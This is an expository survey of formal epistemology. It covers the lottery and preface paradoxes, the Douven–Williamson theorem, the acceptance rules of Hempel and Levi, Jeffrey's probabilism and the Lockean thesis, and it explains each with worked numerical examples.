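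He also thought that careful science already involves this kind of inconsistency. Kyburg (2013), in *Probabilistic Acceptance*, a paper from the 1990s, gives the example of measurement. We can be sure of each measurement that it is accurate to within three standard deviations, and equally sure that a thousand or so will include one that is not. This is roughly right if errors are independent and follow the normal curve. Each measurement then has a probability of about 0.997 of being that accurate, and a thousand measurements have a probability of about 0.93 of including one that is not. It takes about 2,200 measurements for the second probability to reach 0.997. Often there is no particular measurement that we should throw out.

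Kyburg kept some logical constraints on belief. He distinguished believing a contradiction, such as that it is raining and not raining, from having beliefs that cannot all be true. The threshold rule never permits believing a contradiction, because a contradiction has probability 0. It also permits believing whatever follows from any single belief, since a consequence is at least as probable as the premise it follows from.

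Kyburg used a simple bound on the probability of a conjunction. If each of k premises has probability at least 1 − ε, their conjunction has probability at least 1 − kε, because the chance that at least one is false cannot exceed the sum of their separate chances of being false. With a threshold of 0.99, a conclusion from two beliefs has probability at least 0.98, a conclusion from ten has at least 0.90, and it takes at least a hundred beliefs to reach a contradiction. Makinson compares conjunction to compressing a digital image, which loses a little quality each time, and recommends conjoining beliefs sparingly. Later defenders of the Lockean thesis argued more fully for giving up closure.

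### Makinson's preface

In 1964 David Makinson, an Oxford graduate student who did not know of Kyburg's work, noticed something odd in the preface to R. L. Wilder's textbook on the foundations of mathematics. Wilder thanked his colleagues and added that "the errors and shortcomings to be found herein" were not their fault. He seemed to believe the book contained errors, though he presumably believed everything he had written in it.

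*The Paradox of the Preface* (Makinson 1965) describes a writer who believes each of the claims in his book. Readers have found mistakes in his earlier books, so he also believes that at least one claim in this one is false. Each of these beliefs seems reasonable, yet they cannot all be true, and the writer can see this. Makinson's argument doesn't use probability, so credences and thresholds cannot be the source of the problem.

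A numerical example helps explain why the writer is reasonable. Suppose his book makes 100 independent claims, so that learning whether some are true would not change his credence in the others, and he has a credence of 0.99 in each. His credence that all of them are true is 0.99 multiplied by itself 100 times, or about 0.37. If the threshold is 0.99, he may believe each claim but not the whole book, so closure fails. It fails even for two claims, whose joint probability is 0.9801.

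His credence that the book contains an error is then about 0.63, well below the threshold for belief. The threshold rule permits the inconsistent beliefs that Makinson described only if the book has at least 459 such claims, because his credence that it contains an error then reaches 0.99.

In 1965 Makinson tentatively suggested that each of the writer's beliefs is rational but the set of them is not. He saw the "perhaps unwelcome" implication that the writer would have to change some individually rational beliefs to make the set rational. By 2012 Makinson was more tolerant of the inconsistency. The writer could drop the admission of error, but that would be overconfident. He could cut claims until he was sure that no error remained, but that would leave a very short book. If each claim had a probability of 0.99 and belief required at least that, he could believe the book as a whole only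 if it contained a single claim. He could also keep checking, but that makes sense only until the effort outweighs the value of the errors he finds. Makinson concluded that people may live with a known inconsistency if it takes a great many beliefs to produce it and the drawbacks of removing it are too great.

Frank Ramsey had come close to the same point in a 1929 note, writing that we can be "nearly certain that one is false and nearly certain of each". But neither he nor John Venn, who discussed a lottery-like case in 1876, stated the principle for combining beliefs on which the paradoxes depend.

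### How the two cases differ

A threshold rule treats the claim that a lottery ticket will lose the same as a claim in a book if the two are equally probable. But beliefs about the tickets in a lottery are related to each other very differently from beliefs about the claims in a book.

| | Lottery of 100 tickets | Book of 100 independent claims |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Credence in each belief | 0.99 | 0.99 |
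| Credence that all 100 are true | 0 | about 0.37 |
| Credence that at least one is false | 1 | about 0.63 |
| Credence in the last one, given that the other 99 are true | 0 | 0.99 |

The ticket holder knows for certain that one of her hundred beliefs is false, while the writer only thinks it likely that his book contains an error. Each time she learns that a ticket has lost, the remaining tickets become likelier to win. But when he confirms a claim, the others stay as probable as they were and the chance of an error falls, reaching 0.01 once he has confirmed 99 claims.

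Intuitions about what to give up also differ. In the lottery case, many people would keep the belief that some ticket will win and deny that a ticket holder should believe outright, before the draw, that her ticket will lose. In the preface case, they would let the writer keep believing his claims, because a historian who stopped believing the claims in her book on these grounds would have nothing to publish. Probability cannot explain this difference, since the belief that a given ticket will lose a million-ticket lottery is far more probable than most claims in history books. Some philosophers later attributed the difference to the ticket holder's evidence, which is purely statistical.

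### Adding exceptions to the threshold rule

Few epistemologists adopted Kyburg's solution. Many wanted to keep closure, and proposed that a high credence makes belief rational unless some special condition holds. They looked for a condition that would hold for beliefs about lottery tickets but not for most other beliefs.

In the 1970s Keith Lehrer proposed that a person should accept a highly probable proposition only if it is more probable than every proposition that competes with it. In a fair lottery, this stops her from believing that any given ticket will lose, because all the tickets are equally likely to win. Kyburg objected with a lottery in which each ticket has a slightly better chance than the one before. The person may accept that the first ticket will lose, since it has the worst chance, then that the second will, and so on until only the last ticket remains. She ends up believing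 that the last ticket will win, though her original credence in this may have been barely above one in a hundred.

The philosophers Igor Douven and Timothy Williamson (2006), in *Generalizing the Lottery Paradox*, discuss three other conditions. A highly probable proposition is not rational to believe if:

- **Pollock:** it belongs to a set of highly probable propositions that is inconsistent, but would be consistent if any one member were left out. John Pollock called this "collective defeat".
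- **Ryan (1996):** it belongs to a set of highly probable propositions whose conjunction is not highly probable.
- **Douven (2002):** it belongs to a set of highly probable propositions, each of which would stop being highly probable if all the others were true.

The lottery tickets meet all three conditions, but the book of 100 claims meets only Sharon Ryan's. Her condition rules out belief in any of the claims, because their joint credence is 0.37. With a threshold of 0.95, even two independent propositions at 0.97 meet it, so neither may be believed. As a set, the 100 claims meet neither of the other conditions, because they are consistent and each keeps its credence of 0.99 given the rest. But if the writer may believe each claim, closure requires him to believe their conjunction, which has a credence of 0.37.

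The book of 459 claims is harder for Pollock. Each claim is highly probable, and so is the proposition that at least one of them is false, but they cannot all be true. By collective defeat, the writer should believe none of these propositions. Pollock's *Justification and Defeat* (1994) offered a theory meant to separate such cases from lotteries. He argued that the claims in a book tend to support one another, and that confirming most of them removes the reason for expecting an error in the rest. The writer may therefore believe every claim and drop the admission in the preface. Lehrer gave similar advice for a different reason. If a person's ideal is to accept every truth and reject every falsehood, accepting that one of her beliefs is false guarantees that she will fall short of it. A writer who follows this advice believes that his 459 claims are all true, although his credence that they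 are is below 0.01.

Pollock's distinction also gives the wrong result for some lotteries. Doerpmund (2013), in *Limitations of Skeptical Default Reasoning*, imagines a lottery with a million tickets in which one draw in a hundred has no winner. As in an ordinary lottery, each losing ticket makes the others slightly more likely to win. But if all tickets but one have lost, the probability that there is a winner drops from 0.99 to about 0.0001, because a draw with no winner is by far the better explanation. By Pollock's reasoning, this removes the reason to expect a winner, so a person may conclude before the draw that every ticket will lose, even though their credence in this is only 0.01.

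Another way to keep both closure and high probability is to take the propositions in order. Gilbert Harman suggested that once a person accepts something, she may treat it as given when she considers the next candidate. With 100 tickets and a threshold of 0.95, she can accept that ticket 1 will lose, then ticket 2, and so on for 81 tickets. With 19 left, the next ticket's probability of losing is only 18/19, or about 0.947. Her beliefs are consistent, but her original credence that all 81 tickets would lose was 0.19, and she would have believed different things if she had started with ticket 100. Kyburg pointed out that combining the beliefs from every order brings back the inconsistency, while keeping only those common to every order leaves no beliefs about individual tickets. Douven, in *The Sequential Lottery Paradox*, argues that Harman's principle leads to a further paradox when combined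 with the principle that high probability is enough for acceptance.

### Korb's construction

The exceptions face a more general problem. Korb (1992) argued in *The Collapse of Collective Defeat* that "one can 'lotterize' just about any inductive inference problem" by dividing the possibilities into many improbable ones. Later writers have usually put the problem in the following form.

Any proposition A that is highly probable but not certain is inconsistent with some consistent collection of highly probable propositions. In a lottery with enough tickets, each ticket is highly likely to lose. The propositions "not A, or ticket 1 loses", "not A, or ticket 2 loses" and so on are therefore also highly probable, since each is at least as probable as that ticket's losing. They are all true if A is false, so they are consistent with each other. But if A is true, they can all be true only if every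 ticket loses, which is impossible.

Suppose the threshold is 0.9 and the visitor from the earlier example has a credence of 0.9 that somebody in the office owns the Ford. She also considers an unrelated lottery with ten tickets. "Nobody in the office owns the Ford, or ticket 1 loses" is false only if somebody there owns the car and ticket 1 wins, so its probability is 1 − 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.91. The same holds for the other nine tickets. These ten propositions and the proposition that somebody in the office owns the Ford each have a probability of at least 0.9.

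- They cannot all be true, but any ten of them can, so she meets Pollock's condition for not believing that somebody in the office owns the car.
- Their joint probability is 0, which meets Ryan's.
- Each has probability 0 given the other ten, which meets Douven's.

The argument about the Ford applies to any proposition that is less than certain. For each one, there is a lottery that rules out believing it, so each rule permits belief only in what is certain.

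Doerpmund replied on Pollock's behalf that if a person already has good reason to believe A, she can use A to rule out the possibilities in which A is false. Collective defeat then applies only to the remaining possibilities and does not affect A. This reply may help Pollock's full theory, in which some reasons defeat others, but it does not help a rule stated purely in terms of probability and consistency, because A is itself a member of the inconsistent set.

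### The Douven–Williamson theorem

Pollock's condition could be amended to apply only when each member of the set makes the others less likely, but Douven and Williamson showed that this brings back the preface paradox. Independent claims don't make one another less likely, so the amended rule permits belief in each claim of a long enough book and also in the proposition that at least one is false. By closure, it is then rational to believe a contradiction. They also proved that no amendment of this general kind can succeed.

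The theorem needs two definitions. An automorphism is a one-to-one mapping of propositions onto propositions that preserves negation, conjunction and probability. A property is structural if, whenever a proposition has it, so does every proposition that an automorphism maps it to. Having a probability above 0.95 is structural, and so is being consistent. The theorem makes these assumptions:

- There are finitely many possible worlds, and all of them are equally probable.
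- The condition that a rule lays down as sufficient for rational belief is structural.
- If it is rational to believe each of two propositions, it is rational to believe their conjunction.

It follows that if any proposition with a probability below 1 meets the condition, it is rational to believe a contradiction.

The proof turns an arbitrary proposition into a lottery. Suppose a rule permits the belief that a fair die will land on four or lower, which has a probability of 2/3 and is false if the die lands on six. Swapping six with one in the list of possible results turns the proposition into "it will land on two, three, four or six". The swap preserves probabilities because all the results are equally likely, so the new proposition meets the same condition and the rule permits belief in it too. Swapping six with two, three or four instead gives three more such propositions. Whatever the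 die lands on, at least one of the five propositions is false, so their conjunction is a contradiction. The same argument works for any uncertain proposition and any number of worlds.

The theorem is broad because any condition defined from structural ones using "and", "or", "not", "all" and "some" is itself structural. A more complicated exception therefore doesn't help if it is stated only in terms of logic, set theory and probability. Applying closure only to beliefs that are consistent with each other doesn't help much either. Douven and Williamson proved that the rule then permits belief in some proposition with a probability no higher than that of a single world, which is one in a million in a set of a million worlds.

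The assumption that the worlds are finite in number and equally probable is the most open to doubt. Douven and Williamson defended it by arguing that a good solution should at least work in the simplest cases, and they proved an approximate version of their theorem for some infinite sets. Smith, in *A Generalised Lottery Paradox for Infinite Probability Spaces*, dropped the assumption for a large class of infinite cases, where any proposition with positive probability can be divided into less probable ones. His version covers propositions whose probability is a rational number. It also requires that a condition that holds of a proposition when we distinguish many possibilities still holds when we distinguish fewer, as Pollock's and Douven's conditions do. Another reply, *The Lottery Paradox Generalized?*, accepts the case against the particular exceptions but denies that the theorem has the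 force Douven and Williamson claimed for it.

The theorem does not rule out several kinds of solution. One can follow Kyburg and give up closure, or hold that it is rational to believe only what is certain. One can also state an exception in terms that go beyond logic and probability. Pollock's full theory did this with the notion of a "projectible" property, roughly one that supports generalization from observed cases, which he never formally defined. Williamson himself preferred to appeal to knowledge. He held that what a person knows has probability 1 on her evidence, and that only propositions with probability 1 are fully acceptable. A rule could also take account of how a credence became high. Douven and Williamson extended the theorem to learning by conditionalization, but not to Jeffrey's rule for uncertain evidence, which can make equally probable worlds unequally probable. They doubted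 that Jeffrey's rule had much significance for epistemology.

Finally, a rule can permit belief only when the possibilities have unequal probabilities. The visitor's credences of 0.6 for Alice, 0.3 for Bob and 0.1 for nobody are all different, so no swap of the possibilities preserves them, and the theorem allows a structural rule to permit the belief that Alice or Bob owns the car. But if she also considers how a fair die will land, she can divide her three possibilities into ten with a probability of 0.1 each: Alice with each of the six faces, Bob with each of three pairs of faces, and nobody. The theorem applies to these ten, and a structural rule that keeps closure and consistency no longer permits the belief. What she can rationally believe about the car would then depend on whether she is also thinking about the die. The rules that philosophers proposed from 2012 onwards to reconcile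 closure with probability have to deal with this dependence.

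## Accepting hypotheses or keeping only probabilities, 1962–1996

Kyburg and Makinson asked which beliefs a person may hold together when none of them is certain. In the 1960s Carl Hempel and Isaac Levi asked what a person stands to gain or lose by believing something. Philosophers then usually spoke of "accepting" a hypothesis, meaning coming to believe it outright. Hempel and Levi treated acceptance as a choice under risk, like a bet with truth and information at stake instead of money. Richard Jeffrey replied that someone who has credences and knows what she wants does not need to accept hypotheses.

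### Hempel's rule

Hempel (1962), in *Deductive Nomological vs. Statistical Explanation*, treated scientific knowledge as the set of statements scientists accept at a given time. He required this set to be consistent and to contain everything that follows from it, because whatever follows from truths is true. When a new hypothesis comes up, a scientist can add it to the set, add its negation, or leave the set as it is. Hempel proposed that she maximize expected utility, as in any other choice. But money and prestige are the wrong rewards for pure research, so he looked for an "epistemic utility", a value that depends only on the aims of inquiry.

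He measured the content of a statement on a scale from 0 to 1. A logical truth has a content of 0, and a statement has more content the more it rules out. If the hypothesis is true, accepting it is worth the amount of content it adds to what the scientist already accepts. If it is false, accepting it costs the same amount. Leaving the set alone is worth 0. Writing c for the probability of the hypothesis given what she already accepts, and m for the content it adds, the expected utility of accepting it is:

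c × m − (1 − c) × m = m × (2c − 1)

This is positive if c is above one half and negative if c is below it, whatever the size of m. So she should accept any hypothesis that is more likely than not, and reject any that is less likely than not. If a coin has a 51% chance of landing heads, she should accept that it will land heads. Hempel thought this "far too liberal" for science. He blamed his measure of utility, and suggested that a better one would also depend on how simple a hypothesis is and how well it ties other accepted statements together.

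The rule also handles Kyburg's lottery badly. Like Harman's principle, it lets the scientist accept that one ticket after another will lose. With a threshold of only one half, she can accept this for 98 of the 100 tickets, even though the probability that all 98 would lose was 0.02 before she started.

### Levi's rule

Levi changed both the options and the utilities in *Gambling with Truth* (1967). Olsson's *The Pragmatism of Isaac Levi* says that most of Levi's later epistemology developed from this book. A person starts with a question that has n possible answers, exactly one of them true. She decides which answers to rule out, and believes that the truth is among the rest, along with everything that follows from this. Her options are therefore the cogent states of belief about the question. The visitor who wonders who owns the Ford has seven options.

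Levi's two basic values are truth and information. Let a true belief earn 1 and a false one 0. A belief that leaves k of the n answers open is uninformative to the degree k/n, and the person pays a penalty of q × k/n for this whether the belief is true or false. If p is her credence that the truth is among the answers left open, the expected utility is:

p − q × k/n

Each answer she leaves open adds its probability to p and q/n to the penalty. She therefore does best to reject every answer with a probability below q/n and keep every answer with a probability above it. If an answer's probability is exactly q/n, keeping it and rejecting it are equally good, and Levi's rule is to keep it.

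Levi called q an index of caution, although a higher q makes a person less cautious. It can be at most 1, because a higher value could make some errors worth more than some truths. The least informative truth, that one of the n answers is correct, is worth 1 − q, and every false belief is worth less than 0.

The visitor's credences are 0.6 for Alice, 0.3 for Bob and 0.1 for nobody in the office. Her seven options have these expected utilities:

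| What she believes | Credence | Expected utility, q = 1 | Expected utility, q = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alice owns it | 0.6 | 0.27 | 0.43 |
| Bob owns it | 0.3 | −0.03 | 0.13 |
| Nobody in the office owns it | 0.1 | −0.23 | −0.07 |
| Alice or Bob | 0.9 | 0.23 | 0.57 |
| Alice or nobody | 0.7 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
| Bob or nobody | 0.4 | −0.27 | 0.07 |
| No answer ruled out | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |

If q is 1, she rejects answers with a probability below 1/3, which leaves only Alice. If q is 0.5, she rejects answers below 1/6, so she rules out only "nobody" and believes that Alice or Bob owns the car. At 0.3 or lower she rules out nothing. Two visitors with the same credences can therefore have different beliefs, both rational, if one minds error more than the other.

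The rule never leads to contradictory beliefs about a single question, because the likeliest of n answers has a probability of at least 1/n and so is never rejected. The answers she rejects have a total probability below q, so her credence in what she believes is always above 1 − q. A visitor who wants to believe only what is more than 95% probable can set q at 0.05, though she will then have no view about the Ford. At the other extreme, suppose a detective with q = 1 has 100 suspects. His credence is 0.0199 that the first is guilty and 0.0099 for each of the others. He will reject the others and believe that the first suspect did it, although his credence that he is wrong is about 0.98.

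In a fair lottery with 100 tickets, each ticket has a probability of 0.01 of winning, and the threshold for rejection, q/100, is never higher than that. Someone who asks which ticket will win therefore rejects none of them and does not believe of any ticket that it will lose. Most people want this verdict, and it follows from the aims of inquiry without a special exception for lotteries. But the result depends on how she divides up the possibilities. If she asks only whether ticket 1 will win, the two answers have probabilities of 0.01 and 0.99. With q at 0.5 she rejects any answer below 0.25, so she believes that ticket 1 will lose. If she asks the same question about each ticket and combines the answers, Kyburg's paradox returns. Closure holds for her beliefs about any one question, but not across questions.

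Dividing the answers differently can even reverse a verdict. Suppose that Alice has six children and, if she owns the Ford, is equally likely to have bought it for any of them. The visitor, with q at 1, now asks who owns the car and, if Alice does, which child it is for. There are eight answers: six about Alice with a probability of 0.1 each, Bob with 0.3 and nobody with 0.1. The visitor rejects every answer with a probability below 1/8, which leaves only Bob, although she has learned nothing new about the car.

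Levi tied each verdict to the question the person is trying to answer, and accepted that different questions could give different verdicts. This makes some sense, because the same statement can be a good answer to one question and hardly an answer to another. It is harder to accept that someone should switch from believing the car is Alice's to believing it is Bob's because she has become curious about Alice's children. Levi later allowed some answers to be more informative than others, so that each answer has its own cutoff instead of q/n. If the six answers about Alice share a weight of 1/3 between them, each has a cutoff of 1/18 and all six survive, so the visitor again believes that the car is Alice's. But somebody has to choose the weights, and her credences do not determine them.

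Levi used the same two values to explain how people should change their beliefs. According to *The value of truth and the value of information* (2006), both matter in his theory when a person adds a belief, but only information matters when she gives one up. This makes sense because giving up a belief can lose information but cannot introduce a new error.

### Jeffrey's reply

Hempel had also described an alternative to his own approach, on which people "accept" a hypothesis only in the sense of acting on it. Suppose a firm has tested a sample from a batch of vaccine and must decide whether to treat the whole batch as pure. The probability that it is pure is 0.99. Using a pure batch gains 1 unit of value, while using an impure one loses 20 units if the patients are animals and 1,000 if they are people. Using the batch then has an expected gain of 0.79 units for animals and an expected loss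 of about 9 for people, so the firm should treat it as pure for animals but not for people. Hempel concluded that in such cases people only choose what to do, without accepting the hypothesis as such.

Jeffrey had come to a similar view in 1956, arguing that a scientist's job is to assign probabilities to hypotheses and leave decisions to the people who have to act. He used this argument against Levi in "Dracula Meets Wolfman: Acceptance vs. Partial Belief", a conference paper published in 1970.

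An example that goes back to Savage illustrates the argument. A cook has broken five good eggs into a bowl and has a sixth that may be rotten. She can break it straight into the bowl, or into a saucer first, which means more washing up. In Genin's version, using the bowl has a utility of 10 if the egg is good and 0 if it is rotten, while using the saucer has a utility of 8 if it is good and 4 if it is rotten. If her credence that the egg is good is 0.6, the bowl has an expected utility of 6 and the saucer 6.4, so she should use the saucer. If her credence is 0.8, the expected utilities are 8 and 7.2, so she should use the bowl.

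Suppose she also believes outright that the egg is good, and reasons from this as a premise. She will then conclude that the bowl is the better choice, since 10 is more than 8. She would already have reached that answer with a credence of 0.8, and it is wrong if her credence is 0.6. The belief is therefore either redundant or harmful, as it would be in any other decision that a person can make by calculating expected utility.

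In a passage that Genin quotes, Jeffrey wrote that Ramsey had "sucked the marrow out of the ordinary notion" of belief and used it to feed a better theory. He allowed that something of value might be left, and asked anyone who had found it to show him.

### Learning without certainty

Conditionalization poses a problem for Jeffrey's position, because a person who conditionalizes must become certain of whatever she learns. If learning always works like this, she still needs outright belief, since her evidence must be something she simply takes to be true. C. I. Lewis had held in 1946 that nothing can be probable unless something is certain. Jeffrey rejected this, and proposed in *Probable Knowledge* (1968, reprinted in 2016) that philosophers should give belief the role they usually give to knowledge.

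In his best-known example, someone looks at a piece of cloth by candlelight. It looks green, but she concedes that it could be blue, or just possibly violet. She becomes certain of nothing about its colour, though her credences change a good deal. Suppose they change as follows, and that she also wonders whether the cloth will sell tomorrow:

| Colour | Credence before looking | Credence after looking | Credence that it will sell, given the colour |
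| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Green | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.4 |
| Blue | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.4 |
| Violet | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.8 |

Jeffrey's rule, which the visitor applied to her colleague's remark about the Ford, weights each old conditional credence by the new credence in that colour:

new(sale) = 0.70 × 0.4 + 0.25 × 0.4 + 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.42

The same calculation gives 0.56 with the probabilities held before looking. Conditionalization is the special case of this rule in which the probability of one of the colours goes to 1.

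She could not have done this by conditionalizing on "the cloth is green", because she isn't certain that it is. If she conditionalized on it anyway and the cloth turned out to be blue in daylight, she couldn't correct her belief by conditionalizing again, because conditionalization never lowers a credence of 1. Jeffrey argued in *Bayesianism with a Human Face* (1983) that people usually can't conditionalize on how something looked to them either, because they have no sentence for it. In an example he took from Persi Diaconis and Sandy Zabell, you are about to hear a recording of Shakespeare that you know is read by either Laurence Olivier or John Gielgud. After hearing the voice, you are 90% sure that it is Gielgud. Something definite in the sound made you think so, but you couldn't describe it or recognize a description of it written by someone else. Jeffrey thought that most everyday recognition,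 of faces, handwriting or food, works this way.

The rule is correct only if the evidence does not change certain conditional credences, a requirement Jeffrey called rigidity. If the candle also reveals a moth hole, the woman's credence in a sale given that the cloth is green should fall, and the table no longer gives the right answer. She can always restore rigidity by listing finer possibilities, such as green with a hole and green without one. But if she lists every possibility separately, this is "simply to start over from scratch", because she has to assign each of them a new credence directly.

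Levi objected that Jeffrey's rule gives no reason why the observer's new credence in green should be 0.70 rather than 0.50. That is true, but conditionalization does not explain why a person should have become certain of her evidence either. Jeffrey held that you can have good reason to be pretty sure a voice was Gielgud's without being able to state the reason. This is plausible for voices and colours, but less so for a scientist, who has to report her evidence to people who did not see it. Hempel had scientific reports in mind when he wrote about accepted statements.

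Jeffrey, like some others, also represented a person's opinion by a set of probability functions. Someone with credences of 0.3 in one proposition and 0.8 in another is committed only to a credence between 0.1 and 0.3 in their conjunction. Jeffrey pointed out that the older, all-or-nothing picture of belief is a special case. If every function in the set gives each proposition either 0 or 1, each function describes one possible world, and the set of them is a proposition that the person believes. This case covers only people who have no degrees of confidence.

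### The Bayesian challenge

Mark Kaplan gave Jeffrey's demand its usual name, the Bayesian challenge, in *Decision Theory as Philosophy* (1996). The challenge is for anyone who thinks belief matters to say exactly how an account of rational human activity would be poorer without it. Jackson puts this as a dilemma. If a person's beliefs and credences recommend the same thing, the beliefs are superfluous, and if they recommend different things, she should follow her credences. In *The Lockean Thesis* (2024), Silva thinks traditional epistemologists can no longer avoid the challenge.

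Genin suggests that defenders of belief have to explain what it adds to credence only because decision theories based on credence came first. If someone had worked out a theory of decision based on outright belief before Savage, Bayesians would now have to explain what credences add. Such theories have begun to appear. In 2013 Hanti Lin proved a theorem in the style of Savage's that relates a person's preferences among acts to her outright beliefs and desires. The theorem shows how beliefs could guide action without credences, but not that they would guide it equally well, and the cook with a credence of 0.6 does better by taking her doubt into account.

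Kaplan himself looked for the role of belief outside practical decisions. On his account, you believe a proposition if you would rather assert it than assert its negation or say nothing, supposing your only aim were to assert the truth about the matter. This preference depends on how confident you are and on how much you value an informative truth compared with avoiding an error. If a true assertion is worth 4 to you, a false one −1 and silence 0, you would rather assert the proposition than stay silent whenever your credence in it is above 0.2, because at 0.2 the expected gain equals the expected loss (0.2 × 4 = 0.8 × 1). Kaplan accepted that people can rationally believe things that are probably false. For example, a historian can believe the whole story told in her long book while knowing that some detail of it is very likely wrong.

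This gives belief a role that high credence does not have, since two people with equal credences may differ in what they would assert. But it gives belief no role in action, and that role is a large part of what people ordinarily mean by the word. Sydney goes to the fridge because she believes there is beer in it, whatever she would assert in an imaginary conversation about the truth. A Bayesian can also reply that the preference to assert follows from the person's credences and values, like any other preference. Belief in Kaplan's sense would then be a useful summary of those credences and values, not a further state of mind.

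Patrick Maher kept the link with assertion but preferred the word "acceptance". In *Betting on Theories* (1993) he took accepting a hypothesis to be the state that a person expresses by sincerely asserting it. He defended a theory of rational acceptance in the tradition of Hempel and Levi, but with fewer restrictions on the utilities. His theory allows that a scientist need not value all information equally, and may prefer accepting a false theory that is close to the truth to accepting nothing. Suppose that accepting a bold theory has utility 10 if it is true and −2 if it is false, and that accepting nothing has utility 0. With a credence of 0.3 in the theory, the expected utility of accepting it is 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 2 = 1.6, so the scientist should accept it.

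That could explain why scientists commit themselves to theories that, judging by past science, will probably turn out to be wrong in some respect. But acceptance then no longer looks much like belief, since someone who accepts a theory with a credence of 0.3 should bet against it at even odds. Maher recognized this and did not claim that acceptance was belief. He thought that the everyday notion of belief assumes a single state behind both what people sincerely say and what they are willing to act on, and that there are really two. Lance, in *Subjective Probability and Acceptance*, groups Maher with Kaplan because neither gives acceptance a role in rational decisions, though both think it matters for assessing theories. Lance regards Jeffrey as more radical, close to the view that all-or-nothing attitudes like acceptance do not matter for any question about what people ought to think or do.

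Bas van Fraassen separated acceptance from belief for another reason. In *The Scientific Image* (1980), he argued that a scientist can accept a theory about atoms without believing that atoms exist. She has to believe only that the theory is empirically adequate, meaning that everything it implies about observable things and events is true. She also commits to working with its concepts and explaining new phenomena in its terms. Believing the whole theory is riskier, because it cannot be true without being empirically adequate. By the probability axioms, her credence in the theory therefore cannot be higher than her credence that it is empirically adequate.

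Acceptance in van Fraassen's sense has two parts, and neither meets the Bayesian challenge. The first is a belief about observable matters, which Jeffrey would replace with a high credence. The second is a commitment to a way of working, which resembles a decision more than an opinion. Paul Horwich objected in 1991 that someone who relies on a theory for every purpose, in research and in practice, simply believes it. To answer him, van Fraassen has to say that believing a theory involves more than using it.

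Other philosophers came to treat acceptance as a policy. L. Jonathan Cohen argued in 1992 that belief is a disposition to feel that something is true, which people cannot switch on at will, while acceptance is a decision to use something as a premise. A defence lawyer can accept that her client is innocent without believing it. In the same year Michael Bratman described a builder who plans on the assumption that each part of the work will cost as much as the estimates allow, because running out of money would be worse than having some left over. The builder doesn't believe this assumption and would not bet on it with a friend.

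Acceptance of this sort is distinct from both credence and belief. It doesn't show that Jeffrey left anything out, because his theory can explain why the builder's credences and the cost of running short make his plan a good policy. But the distinction matters for the lottery and the preface, because philosophers who argue that a person may "accept" something improbable, or must accept the conjunction of whatever she accepts, are sometimes talking about premises she has agreed to use, not what she thinks is true.

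### Doing without belief

Jackson counts Jeffrey, Maher, Stephen Stich and Richard Pettigrew (in 2016) among those who have expressed sympathy for the stronger form of eliminativism, the view that nobody has outright beliefs. The weaker form is only the view that a theory of rationality can do without them.

The best evidence for some form of eliminativism is how easily it deals with the paradoxes. The ticket holder's credences and the writer's obey the probability axioms, and they are enough to settle any bet, or any decision about whether to check another footnote. They conflict with no principle about combining beliefs, because an eliminativist posits no beliefs to combine. An eliminativist can also say that once the credences are known, nothing remains to find out about whether the ticket holder really believes that ticket 1 will lose. Eliminativism therefore needs no exception to the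 threshold rule, no index of caution like Levi's and no choice of question. Credences also record differences in confidence that belief leaves out.

But Jeffrey's argument from decisions shows only that an ideal reasoner, who had credences in everything relevant and could calculate with them, would not need outright beliefs in order to act. Tversky and Kahneman found that actual people make systematic mistakes with probabilities, and the argument doesn't show that such people get by without beliefs. Terence Horgan even thinks that people typically have no credences at all, and compares Bayesian epistemology to alchemy for that reason. Jeffrey's case is therefore much stronger for the claim that an ideal theory can do without belief than for the claim that people have none. Later critics have looked for a role for belief where his argument doesn't apply, such as in reasoning with limited time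 and memory, or in blaming each other.

The stronger claim, that nobody believes anything, also makes many ordinary statements false. It would be false that Sydney thinks there is beer in the fridge, and false that people once believed the earth to be the centre of the universe. Most philosophers hold that knowing something involves believing it, so ordinary claims to knowledge would be false as well. Jackson calls this an extensive error theory, meaning a theory on which a whole area of ordinary talk is mistaken. People have accepted error theories before, about witches for example, but they did so because they found better explanations of illness and bad harvests. In contrast, we can still successfully predict where Sydney will walk by saying that she thinks there's beer in the fridge. An eliminativist can reply that this works because her credence is high. Her high credence does explain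 why the sentence is useful, but it would explain equally well why the sentence is true.

A Bayesian who is impressed by Jeffrey's argument but unwilling to deny that people believe things can say that believing something is having a high enough credence in it. Richard Foley took this view in the early 1990s. Similarly, someone who knew everybody's height in centimetres could predict who will bump their head on a low doorway just as well without the word "tall", but she would still think that some people are tall, and that being tall is having enough height.

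## Outright belief as high credence, 1992–2014

Foley introduced his proposal in a 1992 article and developed it in *Working Without a Net* (1993). He called talk of belief "a simple way of categorizing our degree of confidence". Someone who says she believes that Trenton is the capital of New Jersey is reporting roughly where her credence falls on the scale. Foley drew the Lockean thesis from this. If believing a proposition is being confident enough of it, then it is rational to believe it exactly when it is rational to be that confident.

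Ordinary explanations of what people do fit the proposal well. In *Great Expectations*, Ganson gives the example of Snow White, who keeps hoping because she believes that her prince will come. The explanation is just as good if we say that she is highly confident he will. Ganson also recalls the night of the 2016 US presidential election. She began it disbelieving that Hillary Clinton would lose and ended it believing it, and her confidence in a Clinton loss rose throughout. If belief had nothing to do with confidence, it would be odd for the two to move together.

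The proposal also lets Foley derive a theory of rational belief from the existing theory of rational credence. It partly answers Jeffrey's challenge too, because belief no longer competes with credence. Foley still had to explain why people would use the coarser description. He answered that they need it to inform one another and to reach decisions together. For example, a textbook could not attach a probability to every sentence, and a jury has to convict or acquit.

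Daniel Hunter also defended an account of belief as high probability, in 1996. In 2008 Scott Sturgeon compared the relation between belief and credence to the relation between red and its shades. A ball is red by being scarlet, crimson or some other shade, and its redness is nothing over and above that shade. Likewise, a person believes something by having a credence of, say, 0.93 or 0.97. He also held that the character of an opinion should match the character of the evidence, so a person should have a precise credence when the chances are known and one that covers a range of values when the evidence is vague. Wheeler (2014), in *Character Matching and the Locke Pocket of Belief*, offers a counterexample to this principle. He also recalls the complaint of probabilists like Jeffrey that the Lockean thesis permits throwing away good information. That complaint has little force against Foley,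 because on his account a believer keeps her credence and just has a rougher way of describing it.

### One threshold or many

Silva finds little agreement about how much confidence is enough for belief, except that the level lies somewhere between 0.5 and 1. It should not be below 0.5, because if it were 0.4, for example, someone with credences of 0.45 and 0.55 in a proposition and its negation would believe both.

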